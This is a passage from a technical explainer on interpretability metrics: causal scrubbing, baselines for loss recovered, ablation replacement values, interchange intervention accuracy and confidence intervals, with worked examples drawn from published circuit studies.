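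Using the network's outputs as labels gives the XOR example a meaningful score. The network's loss is then 0, and the scrubbed and baseline losses are both 0.5, so the hypothesis recovers 0 per cent. In the offset example, scrubbing changes the output by 2 in half of the cases, an average change of 1.

Researchers have to compare the outputs input by input. The XOR network outputs 1 on half of the inputs both before and after scrubbing, so the overall distribution of its outputs doesn't change.

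The researchers who devised the two examples replied that cancellation could still occur with KL divergence, because averaging is the main cause. The commenter answered that if two networks behave differently, the divergence must be above zero on at least one input. The commenter is right about cancellation across inputs, because divergence is never negative, so other inputs cannot offset a positive value. But errors can also cancel within a single run. In the sine example, the hypothesis matches the network's output everywhere, so comparing outputs under the same interventions cannot reveal the two missing components.

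### The worst permitted replacement

Another remedy is to let an opponent choose among the permitted replacements. The discussion of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* included several versions of this test, which catch different errors.

In Buck Shlegeris's version, the opponent proposes a second hypothesis, and scrubbing makes only the replacements that both hypotheses permit. The opponent can forbid some replacements but cannot control the random draws among the rest. In the XOR example, the opponent would forbid exchanges between 01 and 11, which lower the loss, and keep those between 00 and 10, which raise it. The average loss would then be 0.75.

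This version fails on the offset example. Whichever exchanges the opponent forbids, the replacements have the same average last number as the originals. The error is never negative, so the mean error stays at 2.

Another commenter described an opponent who picks one replacement for a whole group of inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. In the offset example, the opponent could replace the last number in each input with 1, which gives errors of 2 and 4 and a mean of 3. But this version misses the error in the XOR example, because any fixed answer is right for one input in each pair and wrong for the other. Choosing the worst replacement separately for each input catches the errors in both examples.

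| Who chooses the replacements | XOR example | Offset example |
|---|---|---|
| Network's own loss, with no replacements | 0.5 | 2 |
| Random choice among all that the hypothesis permits | 0.5 | 2 |
| Opponent forbids some replacements | 0.75 | 2 |
| Opponent picks one replacement per group | 0.5 | 3 |
| Opponent picks the worst replacement for each input | 1 | 3 |

The researchers expected an adversarial test to catch both examples. The strictest version in the table would catch both, but Shlegeris's would not. However, if the replacements affect the output partly through random noise, the opponent in the strictest version picks the draw that is worst for the hypothesis each time, so a hypothesis that is right about everything except the noise may score very badly.

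Redwood Research had already considered letting an opponent add details to a hypothesis. In the guessing game, the opponent would add the game mode. Scrubbing could then no longer swap easy inputs with hard ones, and the average would drop from about 2.6 points to the network's real 0.25. A large change like this shows that the original hypothesis left out something important.

But the opponent may need to describe the network using different parts, and Redwood Research did not know how to combine two incompatible descriptions. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, had studied essentially the same problem without solving it. Redwood Research also suspected that no efficient test could reject every false hypothesis.

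### Does an explanation have to cover noise?

Comparing individual outputs penalises a hypothesis for leaving out noise. Participants in the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* disagreed about whether a metric should do this.

One commenter defended comparing average losses, arguing that researchers sometimes want to explain the average itself. For example, they may want to know why a network does well on a validation set so that they can predict how it will do on new data. Some of the network's behaviour may be irrelevant to this. Features that share activations can interfere with each other essentially at random, and a heuristic may fire on some inputs without affecting average performance. An explanation that omits these effects gets many individual outputs wrong, so it has a high KL divergence. But if the interference is random, understanding it would not help predict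 whether the main mechanism works on new data.

Redwood Research prefers average loss for a similar reason. If a metric compared the full range of outputs, researchers would have to explain even the behaviour of a network with random weights, which does nothing interesting. Redwood Research's appendix analyses a single neuron that stores two unrelated variables, so that each interferes with reading the other. Scrubbing replaces the interference on one input with the interference from another. The individual errors change, but the average loss stays about the same. Redwood Research counts this as a success, because the network does store both variables in one neuron and tolerate the resulting errors.

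The commenter who had proposed KL divergence disagreed. Suppose the hypothesis is that only the sign of an activation matters. Doubling the activation should then have no effect. If doubling it changes the outputs but leaves the average loss the same, its size does affect the computation, and the hypothesis is wrong. The commenter also worried that researchers could defend almost any hypothesis by dismissing its failures as small random fluctuations.

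This side of the argument also relies on the premise that a part of the network that makes no difference on average in one dataset may be crucial in another. A heuristic that fires without helping much on the test data could be essential elsewhere, and a leftover memorised pattern that does no harm there could ruin performance on new inputs. The commenter expected such cases to be fairly common. A network that has learned a very general solution probably contains many checks for exceptions that rarely matter in a narrow dataset. Researchers who ignored those checks might wrongly conclude that the solution was narrow.

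A similar exchange followed Redwood Research's appendix. A participant imagined a network that has learned sin(x) and a test set whose labels are all 0. A hypothesis under which the scrubbed network outputs cos(x) could have the same average squared error, although the two functions are very different. One reply was that the metric should match the question. If researchers want to know why the network is close to sin(x), they should measure the distance from sin(x). If they compare average losses on these labels, they only test an explanation of why the network does as badly as it does, and cos(x) does equally badly. The participant objected that, with an opaque network, nobody knows in advance that sin(x) is the right function for comparison. Even then, researchers can compare the scrubbed network's outputs with those of the original network.

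Both sides in the *Practical Pitfalls* discussion want explanations that predict behaviour on new data, but they disagree about what researchers may assume about the parts they leave out. The offset example supports the critic of averages. Suppose the last number in new data is always 50. If the network ignored it and added 2 to the sum of the other numbers, its answers would be wrong by 48, whereas the real network would still be wrong by only 2. Researchers could not have predicted this difference from the perfect score on the original data.

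The interference in Redwood Research's neuron is systematic, as is the network's use of the last number, so a defender of averages can't distinguish the two cases by calling only the interference noise. The interference depends on the value of the second variable. It behaves like noise in the test data because that variable is unrelated to the first and usually close to zero. If the second variable were often large in new data, the interference would grow, and the original average would no longer be a good guide. A match in average loss therefore supports predictions only for data in which the omitted features behave as they did in the test. Reporting the size of the divergence from the network's own outputs alongside the average would show researchers how much they are relying on that assumption.

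## The choice of baseline

Researchers use "baseline" for both the performance that counts as 0% when they convert a loss into a percentage and the value they substitute for an activation they want to remove. Changing either one can move a score by tens of percentage points, even if the network and the hypothesis stay the same.

### What counts as zero

The fraction of loss recovered needs a baseline loss, and there are three common candidates:

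- **Shuffled labels:** keep the network's answers, but score each one against the correct answer to a different input.
- **A constant guess:** ignore the network and give every input the same probabilities, set to how common each answer is in the data.
- **A corrupted input:** run the network on an altered input that lacks the clue it needs.

Redwood Research chose shuffled labels because it wanted to explain why the network makes its guesses. Someone who didn't know how the network works could only propose that its answers are unrelated to its inputs. Under that hypothesis, scrubbing may swap any answer for any other, which has the same effect as shuffling the labels. A hypothesis that explains nothing therefore scores zero per cent. Redwood Research acknowledges that shuffled labels give a higher loss than a calibrated guess made with no information about the input, and its study of the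 bracket network shows how large the difference is.

### A score of 72 per cent that is worse than guessing

The bracket network is a transformer with three layers of two attention heads each. It classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced, with 99.99 per cent accuracy on the strings in the study. The researchers thought it ran two tests. The count test checks that the string has as many opening as closing brackets and starts with an opening one. The depth test counts from the right-hand end of the string and checks that opening brackets never outnumber closing ones. Under their hypothesis, two heads carry the result of the count test and a third carries that of the depth test.

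Only 26 per cent of the strings balance, so a constant guess of a 26 per cent chance for every string has a loss of −(0.26 ln 0.26 + 0.74 ln 0.74) = 0.573. Shuffled labels give a loss of 4.30, and the network's own loss is 0.0003. The last column of the table shows the result of the usual formula with the constant guess as the baseline.

| Hypothesis | Scrubbed loss | Score against shuffled labels | Score against constant guess |
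|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests, but without the check on the first bracket | 0.52 | 88% | 9% |
| Both tests in full | 0.30 | 93% | 48% |
| Also how the network computes the count test | 0.53 | 88% | 8% |
| Also how the network computes the depth test | 0.68 | 84% | −19% |
| Both of these additions | 1.22 | 72% | −113% |

The most detailed hypothesis recovers 72 per cent of the loss against shuffled labels, but its loss is more than twice that of someone who never looks at the brackets. (The researchers pointed this out themselves in a later comment. They gave the score there as 80 per cent, but the losses in their original table work out to 72.)

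Shuffled labels produce such a high loss because the network is very confident. When we pair its answers with labels at random, about 38 per cent are wrong, so a loss of 4.30 means that the loss averages about 11 per wrong answer. This is the loss when the network gives the label it was paired with a probability of about 1 in 70,000. A less confident network with the same accuracy would have a lower baseline.

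The high baseline also makes differences between hypotheses look small. Adding the check on the first bracket cut the loss from 0.52 to 0.30, which raises the score by 5 percentage points with shuffled labels as the baseline and by nearly 40 with the constant guess.

The researchers agreed that they should have listed the constant guess, but they still considered the explanation meaningful. The scrubbed network remains very confident, so its mistakes add heavily to the loss, and they expected that rescaling its probabilities would make it much better than a constant guess. A rough calculation partly supports them. Under the most detailed hypothesis, the scrubbed network is right 82 per cent of the time, whereas always answering "unbalanced" is right 74 per cent of the time. If we keep only its answers and attach 82 per cent confidence to each, the loss is −(0.82 ln 0.82 + 0.18 ln 0.18) =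 0.47. This is lower than the constant guess's loss of 0.573, but it closes only 18 per cent of the gap between the constant guess and the original network. The hypothesis captures some of what the network uses, though less than a reader might infer from "72 per cent".

### When the baseline changes the order

The bracket hypotheses rank in the same order under either baseline because, for a single behaviour, neither the baseline loss nor the network's own loss depends on the hypothesis. A higher scrubbed loss therefore always means a lower score, as long as the baseline loss is greater than the network's own loss.

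The order can change when researchers compare hypotheses about different behaviours. Here is an invented example with two tasks:

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Network's own loss | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Scrubbed loss | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Loss with shuffled labels | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Loss of a constant guess | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Score against shuffled labels | 80% | 75% |
| Score against constant guess | 33% | 64% |

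Scrubbing raises the loss by 1.0 in task A and by 0.5 in task B. If the baseline uses shuffled labels, the gap between the baseline loss and the network's loss is so much wider in task A that the increase is a smaller fraction of the gap there than in task B. If the baseline is a constant guess, the gaps are almost equal, and the hypothesis about task B scores much higher.

The published scores for brackets and induction heads are not comparable because they use different baselines. The induction study used the loss without the two induction heads, 0.213, as its baseline. If it had used a loss of 1, the original induction hypothesis would have scored 96 per cent instead of 35.

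Researchers who use a corrupted input as the baseline must also choose how to corrupt it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several ways to corrupt the sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer instead of "Mary", whereas changing it to "Alice" removes the clue to which of the two is right. Suppose a model prefers "Mary" over "John" as the next word by 3 points on the original sentence, by −3 on the "Mary" version and by 0 on the "Alice" version. A circuit that prefers "Mary" by 1.5 points on the original sentence would then recover 75 per cent of the model's preference if the "Mary" version sets the zero point, and 50 per cent if the "Alice" version does.

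### Dividing by a small gap

All these percentages divide by the gap between the network's performance and the baseline, so they become unstable when the gap is small. Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, found this when they looked for circuits that explain a language model's answer to a single question. They measured performance as the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. Three multiple-choice questions about marketing gave these results:

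| Question | Full model | Model on corrupted question | Circuit | Usual score | Bounded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0 |

On the second question, the model does better on the corrupted version than on the original, so the gap is negative. The circuit does worse than the model does on either version, yet its score on the usual metric is above 1.

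Wu and Barez instead propose a bounded score: 1 minus the ratio of the circuit's distance from the full model to the size of the gap, with a minimum of 0. It treats overshooting and undershooting alike and prevents one extreme case from dominating an average. But it still depends on the gap. The circuits for the first and third questions both score 0, although one is 0.14 from the full model and the other is 1.09 away.

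An extreme score does not necessarily mean that a circuit is bad. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) measured how far the usual score was from 1, the score of a perfect circuit. The distance was small for most sentences of one type but reached about 20 for one sentence, even though they had searched for a circuit for each sentence separately. Sentences with extreme values usually had a gap close to zero, and the circuit's actual output tended to be closer to the model's on those sentences than on others. Wu and colleagues conclude that such scores should not be compared between sentences but are still useful for tracking how a circuit improves as it grows.

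Small gaps also affect averages. Suppose a model's margin for the right answer is 4 points on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's margins are 3 and 0.5. If we average the margins first, the circuit recovers 3.5/4.1, or 85 per cent. If we calculate a percentage for each prompt first, we get 75 and 500 per cent, which average 288. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of arithmetic in language models, averages the percentages, and its search stops at a circuit that scores between 99 and 101 per cent. A circuit can score in that range without being close to the model on most prompts, because a few very high percentages can offset many low ones.

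### A chance level for interchange intervention accuracy

The formula for interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) has no baseline, so readers tend to compare scores with 0 or 50 per cent. A better comparison is the score of a site that has no effect on the output. Swapping activations there never changes the base answer, so the test passes whenever the high-level model predicts no change.

For the network that computes "x₁ and x₂" and scores 81.25 per cent, the high-level model predicts a change in 8 of the 32 swaps. A site with no effect would therefore pass the other 24 and score 75 per cent. The rescaled score is

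(IIA − chance level)/(100 − chance level) = (81.25 − 75)/(100 − 75) = 25%

The network passes four of the eight swaps that should change the answer and 22 of the 24 that should not. Its total of 26 is only a quarter of the way from the baseline score of 24 to the maximum of 32.

The chance level depends on the task and on which swaps researchers draw. In the equality task with three shapes, if researchers draw all inputs equally often, a pair is equal a third of the time. A swap then changes whether the left pair is equal in 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 of cases, so a site with no effect on the output scores 5/9, or 56 per cent.

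Different chance levels can reverse the order of two scores, just as different baseline losses can. In the benchmark results for Llama-3.1 8B, distributed alignment search scored 58 per cent for the country of a city and 54 per cent for the carry in addition. Half of the swaps in the city task should leave the answer unchanged, so chance is 50 per cent. For the carry, the benchmark's researchers described 31 per cent as chance on a smaller model. If the same level applies to Llama, the rescaled scores are 16 per cent for the country and 33 per cent for the carry.

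A site with no effect is too low a bar when a search has fitted the alignment. Sutter and colleagues reached 100 per cent on networks with random weights by using flexible alignments, so the same score on a trained network would be no evidence for the hypothesis. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a statistical test for this problem. Researchers repeat the whole analysis on many networks that cannot contain the supposed mechanism, for example because their weights are random, and calculate

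p = (1 + number of these networks that score at least as high)/(1 + number of these networks)

If none of 19 such networks matches the trained network's score, p is 1/20, or 0.05. Choosing which networks to use is again a choice of baseline. Comparing against networks with random weights tests whether training matters at all, while partly trained networks set a harder standard.

### What to put in place of an activation

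The other kind of baseline is the replacement value, which is usually zero, an average or the activation from another input (resampling). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a network. Redwood Research gives three arguments for preferring resampling to both zero and the average, although the average looks more principled than zero.

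Like zero, a component's average activation may be far from any value the component usually takes. If the activations form a ring, for example, their average lies in the empty middle, and training has not shaped how later components respond to it.

Setting an irrelevant component to its average value can make it look important. Suppose a network that predicts numbers outputs larger ones when one component is set to its average. Averaging that component then worsens the loss on data where the network's predictions are usually too high, and improves it where they are usually too low. Neither result shows that the network uses the component on those data.

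A constant value also removes variation that may matter. Redwood Research imagines a network with three modules that was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. The network normally uses the first two modules, but when the second is off, it uses the third. Zeroing the second module triggers this backup, so the module appears to do nothing. Replacing its activation with one from another input gives the network wrong information without triggering the backup, so performance falls.

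Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which uses whichever constant gives the ablated network the lowest average loss. Zero and the average are both constants, so neither can give a lower loss on the same data. This largely removes the harm from an unlucky choice of constant, but it doesn't answer the objection about variation.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* uses mean ablation despite these objections, because the full requirements of causal scrubbing proved much harder to meet. The paper argues that the loss of faithfulness is modest and that mean ablation gives much more complete circuits than copying activations from a matched prompt.

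Exchanging activations between matched prompts can miss part of a circuit because it preserves whatever the prompts share. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Exchanging activations between these prompts can find components that distinguish the two people, but not components that detect that the answer is a country. Replacing activations with their average over varied text removes much of this shared information, so the circuit has to include the components that supply it.

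### One circuit, many scores

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) measured how much such choices matter, using GPT-2's widely studied circuit for indirect object identification. The researchers who found the circuit had reported that it recovers 87 per cent of the model's preference for the right name. They had replaced the output of each attention head outside the circuit with its average over sentences containing three different names. They had also treated each position in the sentence separately, so a head could belong to the circuit at one word and not at another.

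Miller and colleagues kept the circuit and varied the test:

- Replacing individual connections instead of whole components gave substantially higher scores.
- Using activations from a single three-name sentence instead of the average gave lower scores. The difference was statistically significant for whole components but not for connections.
- Ignoring the distinction between positions gave lower scores.
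- Averaging over more three-name sentences gave higher scores.
- Calculating a percentage for each sentence before averaging gave substantially higher scores, and a few sentences scored tens of thousands of per cent.

The researchers who found the circuit described it as a set of connections at particular positions, so the test that best fits their hypothesis is one that replaces connections and distinguishes between positions. The median score in that test was well over 100 per cent. Miller and colleagues say that this result would have made the researchers less confident and might have led them to a different circuit.

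They also showed that the replacement value partly determines what the correct circuit is. They used a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each position in a text, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are x. One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Copying this connection's activation from another input changes nothing, so the circuit can leave the connection out, but setting the activation to zero removes the position information, so the circuit must include the connection.

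Three automatic search methods appeared to fail because they used resampling or an approximation to it, while earlier researchers had compared the methods' results with the circuit that zero ablation requires. When Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit as the standard and adapted two of the methods to search for connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

They advise choosing the replacement based on the question. Zero ablation suits researchers who want to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all. Averaging over similar sentences suits those who take it for granted that the model outputs a name and want to know how it picks the right one.

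### The same circuits under different replacements

Studies from 2026 find the same sensitivity in newer models. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes circuits for completing Python documentation, found by replacing activations with those from corrupted prompts. Under mean ablation, accuracy fell to zero for circuits in Gemma-3 1B and Llama-3.2 3B, while a circuit in Llama-3.2 1B still scored 92 per cent. Circuits that withstood other replacements generally kept most of the network, which suggests the choice of replacement matters more when more of the network is replaced.

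A finding can also depend on the choice of replacement. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits did slightly better on the kind of input the researchers had extracted them from. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resampling, but it was significant in none under mean ablation and vanished under zero ablation. The researchers conclude that it came from the resampled activations rather than real specialisation. But the evidence from zero ablation is weaker than it looks, because replacing connections with zeros cut accuracy to 0.5 per cent or less in the larger models, which left little to compare.

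Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether the replacement changes which of two circuits scores better. They started with published circuits and made variants of the same size by exchanging some components for others. They then scored each variant by how close its output probabilities were to the full model's. As a separate standard, they measured how often each variant gave the same answer as the model on new prompts, or, for the task of completing a range of years, how often it gave a valid answer. The table shows how often the score preferred the variant that did worse by this standard:

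| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Completing a range of years | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Completing Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Completing an acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

With zero ablation on the year task, the score ranked the worse circuit higher more than half the time, and these mistakes lowered accuracy by an average of 25.5 percentage points. The comparison favours resampling, because the separate standard also used it. But even with resampling, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 4 to 8 per cent of pairs, and in 13 to 24 per cent when the circuits came from automatic search methods.

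Geng and colleagues suspected that the replacements disturb the components that remain in the circuit, since those components still receive signals from outside it. They selected 100 pairs that the score had put in the wrong order and restored some of the outside signals to their normal values. This corrected the order in 96 pairs, and in 60 of them restoring about 5 per cent of the groups of outside signals was enough. The corrected pairs included 49 of the 50 that used resampling, so an activation from a real input can still be unsuitable when it arrives alongside activations from a different input. They tried up to 50 restorations for each pair and looked only for ones that corrected the order, although the correction also had to hold on new prompts. The result shows that the replacements contribute to wrong rankings, but not that restoring signals would improve rankings in general.

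A better-designed experiment can make the replacement value matter less. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a search for backup heads in GPT-2, which take over when other heads fail. The score is the probability that a real backup ranks above a non-backup head, so 0.5 is chance. Ablating one head at a time scored 0.60 with zeros, 0.69 with resampling and 0.75 with averages. A method that accounts for joint ablations scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with every replacement tested. The choice of experiment mattered more here than the choice of value because backups do little until another head fails.

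The two kinds of baseline can also be linked, because the value that replaces ablated activations can determine the score's zero point. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), for example, sets zero at the performance of a model in which every component has its average activation. Suppose the right answer's margin over the wrong one is 4 points in the full model. If ablated activations are replaced with their averages, and the margin is 3 in the circuit and 1 in the fully ablated model, the circuit recovers 2/3 of the performance, or 67 per cent. If they are replaced with zeros, and the margins fall to 2 and −6, the circuit recovers 8/10, or 80 per cent, so its score rises even though its performance is worse.

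## Which interventions are drawn, and how many

After choosing a baseline and a replacement value, researchers must decide which base and source inputs to pair and how many pairs to test. The choice of pairs determines what the score measures, and testing more pairs makes the score more precise.

### A score describes a population of interventions

Researchers test a few hundred or a few thousand swaps and use the average to estimate how often the network and the high-level model would agree across all the swaps they could have drawn. Testing more swaps makes the estimate more precise, but it still applies only to the population the swaps came from, just as a poll of pensioners measures only pensioners' opinions however many take part.

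Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to state their estimand, the quantity that would answer their question if they could compute it exactly, and the class of interventions it involves. In one of their examples, changing a language model's activations makes it refuse requests. A successful experiment shows that the change works under the tested conditions, but not that it would work against new ways of tricking the model into complying.

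### Pairs that share the tested value

If the base and source inputs have the same value for the tested variable, the swap should not change the output, so even a site with no effect on the output passes the test.

Mueller and colleagues warn that naive sampling can leave out crucial cases, and their addition task shows how much the mix of pairs affects the score. Half of the pairs are random, and in about half of those, only one of the two sums needs a carry. In the remaining pairs, such as 17 + 75 paired with 11 + 71, exactly one sum always needs a carry. A site with no effect would therefore score about 50 per cent on the random pairs, 0 on the others and 25 per cent overall.

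In general, if s is the share of pairs with the same tested value, then

IIA = s × (accuracy on pairs with the same value) + (1 − s) × (accuracy on pairs with different values)

Changing s can reverse the order of two hypotheses, as in this invented example:

| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on pairs with the same value | 98% | 80% |
| Accuracy on pairs with different values | 60% | 75% |
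| IIA if 80% of pairs have the same value | 90.4% | 79% |
| IIA if 50% do | 79% | 77.5% |
| IIA if none do | 60% | 75% |

Swapping between inputs that share the variable's value is still useful because, as in causal scrubbing, it can reveal that a site also holds other information. Hypothesis B fails a fifth of these swaps, so its site probably does. But passing them is weak evidence that a site holds the variable.

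Papers differ in how they treat swaps that should leave the output unchanged. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* calls a pair "impactful" if the swap should change the high-level model's output, and it uses only impactful pairs to calculate success rates when comparing locations in the network. Its main measure, the largest set of examples within which every swap works, is less strict. The set needs only one impactful pair, so almost all its swaps could be ones that should change nothing. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) uses only pairs for which the expected output differs from the original one, so a site with no effect scores zero.

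The pairs also determine which hypotheses a score can distinguish. In Mueller and colleagues' multiple-choice task, one variable is the position of the right answer and another is its letter. Suppose the right answer is the fourth option, D, in the base and the second option, B, in the source. Swapping either variable should give B, so this pair can't show which variable a site holds. If the source labels its options P, Q, R and S instead, swapping the position should still give B, but swapping the letter should give Q. The benchmark includes pairs in which both the position and the letters change.

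### How a common case can hide a missing variable

*Bucketing the Good Apples* reports an experiment in which the mix of inputs hid part of a computation. The researchers fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model to compute "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are comparisons between input tokens and each is true half the time. They deliberately started with a hypothesis with only one variable, the final answer. Using distributed alignment search, they found a site in layer 7 where swapping this variable worked about 78 per cent of the time.

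The researchers then grouped together inputs whose activations could be swapped successfully in both directions. A and B were both true for every input in one group and for none in the other. IIA was high within each group but low between them, which suggested that the site didn't hold the whole answer.

A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the site holds only C, and the rest of the network handles A and B. The swaps then succeed at these rates:

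| Are A and B both true? | Share of pairs | Swaps that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| In neither input | 56.25% | 100% |
| In both inputs | 6.25% | 100% |
| In only one of them | 37.5% | 50% |

The total is 81.25 per cent, close to the measured score. The perfect score in the second row is almost uninformative, because the answer is always true when A and B are both true, so every pair in that row has the same tested value. The total also depends heavily on how common each case is. If A and B were both true in only one input in a hundred, the same site would score 99 per cent, and few researchers would look for a missing variable.

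### Mild and severe swaps

The number of units that researchers swap at once also defines the population. Amir Asiaee measured its effect in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, using a network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with over 98 per cent accuracy. The network has two hidden layers of 512 units. Asiaee reduced the second to 64, 128 or 256 units by four methods:

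- **Hard pruning:** set units to zero and remove their outgoing weights.
- **Affine replacement:** merge units using learned affine maps (weighted sums plus a constant), then build them into a smaller network.
- **Variance-based pruning:** remove the units whose activations vary least over the training data.
- **Random pruning:** remove units at random.

The smaller network serves as the high-level model. Each test uses two images and swaps each retained unit with probability p, making the matching swap in the original network. The score is the share of tests in which the two networks then predict the same digit. With 128 units, a test swaps 64 on average if p is 0.5 and about 13 if p is 0.1.

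| Units kept | Method | Score at p = 0.5 | Score at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Affine replacement | 46.2% | 92.9% |
| 64 | Variance-based pruning | 36.4% | 63.3% |
| 128 | Affine replacement | 48.3% | 95.6% |
| 128 | Variance-based pruning | 49.3% | 91.7% |
| 256 | Affine replacement | 55.9% | 98.4% |
| 256 | Variance-based pruning | 68.9% | 99.0% |

The higher-scoring method changes with p only with 128 units. Variance-based pruning leads by one point at p = 0.5, and affine replacement leads by nearly four points at p = 0.1. But the scores at p = 0.5 have a margin of error of ±4.6 points, so the one-point lead may be due to chance, and the results don't establish that the better method depends on p.

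The change in the scores themselves is much clearer. None of the 12 reduced networks came close to 90 per cent at p = 0.5, but several exceeded it at p = 0.1. Hard pruning scored about 10 per cent at every size, roughly what guessing among ten digits would achieve. Both values of p have drawbacks. Mild swaps keep the activations close to those of a real image but probably leave most answers unchanged, so they may test little beyond ordinary agreement between the networks. Severe swaps test more but mix two images in a way the network never encounters in normal use. Asiaee recommends reporting results for both weak and strong interventions.

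The swap probability p also affected how much the choice of discrepancy measure mattered. Asiaee compared exact agreement on the digit with two measures of the distance between the networks' outputs, one of them the KL divergence, capped at 1. For p up to 0.2, all the scores were between 94 and 99 per cent and their intervals overlapped. At p = 0.5, exact agreement gave 67.4 per cent and KL divergence gave 57.8 per cent, with no overlap between their intervals. The intervals at the lower values of p were 6.7 points wide, so the measures could still have differed there by smaller amounts.

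### How many swaps to test

Once the population is fixed, a confidence interval shows how far the sample average might be from the true one. The simplest version uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only that the draws are independent and every score lies between 0 and 1. If researchers fix the number of draws n in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error is no more than

√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

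To estimate IIA to within 2 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05), researchers need n to be at least ln(40)/(2 × 0.02²), or 4,612 swaps. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many.

Many published scores rest on small samples. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how language models find the largest of several numbers, reports scores from 400 pairs with error bars of one standard error. For an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 50 per cent, one standard error is 2.5 points. The usual 95 per cent interval extends 4.9 points either way, and the one from Hoeffding's inequality extends 6.8. Readers who treat the error bars as the full range of plausible scores will be too confident.

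Pairs that reuse inputs don't meet the requirement for independent draws. A thousand inputs make a million ordered pairs, but each input appears in about 2,000 of them, so one unusual input can cause many failures. A million such pairs therefore provide much less evidence than a million independent draws.

### Checking the score during the test

Researchers often look at the score after 100 swaps, again after 500, and stop when it seems good enough. This invalidates the ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval, whose guarantee holds only for a single look at a sample size chosen in advance. Each further look gives a lucky run another chance to push the whole interval above the target. With unlimited checking, the interval would eventually miss the true value, provided the scores vary at all.

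A confidence sequence solves this problem. It gives a new interval after every draw, with a 95 per cent chance that all of the intervals contain the true average. Researchers can then check as often as they like and stop whenever they want. One way to build such a sequence is to divide the permitted 5 per cent chance of error among all possible sample sizes. The interval after n draws gets a share of

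δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

This allows about a 3 per cent chance of error after the first draw, 0.8 per cent after the second and less after each later draw, for a total of 5 per cent, but it makes the interval wider. The margin of error for Asiaee's scores at p = 0.5 is 4.6 points after 5,000 draws. It would have been 1.9 points if Asiaee had fixed the sample size in advance and looked only once.

A narrower sequence takes account of how much the scores vary. For each possible value of the true average, an imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets that the value is wrong. If the value is right, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching £20. Researchers can therefore rule out a value once the gambler betting against it reaches £20. When nearly all swaps succeed, they can rule out low values quickly.

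In Asiaee's experiments, this method reduced the draws needed by a factor of 10 to 30. For example, it took 64 draws instead of 1,141 to show that variance-based pruning with 256 units scored at least 90 per cent at p = 0.1. For affine replacement with 256 units, it took 342 draws instead of 9,849 to show a score of at least 95 per cent. The savings are this large because the scores are close to 100 per cent, where the results hardly vary, and they would be smaller for a score near 50 per cent.

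Asiaee also tested whether the intervals remain reliable under repeated checking. In 500 simulated runs, a program checked the result after every ten draws and stopped if the interval excluded a chosen value. The betting intervals with a 95 per cent guarantee contained the true average in 96.6 per cent of runs. The wider, more conservative Hoeffding sequence contained it in every run.

The method also works for circuits in GPT-2. Asiaee measured how much of the model's preference for the right name returned when activations from a normal prompt replaced those in a corrupted one. Circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads recovered between 95.9 and 97.2 per cent. After 2,000 draws, the margin of error was about 7 points with Hoeffding's inequality and 0.5 points with betting. Both methods need scores with fixed limits, so Asiaee capped the recovery on each prompt at 100 per cent, which means that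 a circuit that greatly overshoots on a prompt still gets a perfect score for it.

Researchers may also want to concentrate on swaps that are likely to fail. They can do this without changing the population if they weight the results. For example, if they draw one kind of swap twice as often as it occurs in the population, each result of that kind counts half as much. The weighted average still estimates the original score, unlike a test in which an opponent picks the worst replacement.

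This targeting didn't reduce the median number of draws in Asiaee's comparison, which used five runs for each method. Ordinary random sampling needed a median of 88 draws to show that one score was below 70 per cent, while a sampler that learned from earlier failures needed 118. Random sampling needed a median of 1,217 draws to show that another score was at least 90 per cent, and the targeted sampler needed 3,800. Targeted sampling may still be useful to researchers who want to collect and study failures.

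### Comparing two hypotheses on the same draws

When researchers compare two hypotheses, they should test both on the same bases, sources and swaps. Otherwise, one hypothesis may score better only because it was tested on easier pairs. Using the same draws also lets researchers count how often the hypotheses give different results, which they can't determine from separate totals.

Suppose A passes 900 of 1,000 swaps and B passes 880. Here are two ways this could happen:

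| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only A passes | 20 | 110 |
| Only B passes | 0 | 90 |
| Both pass | 880 | 790 |
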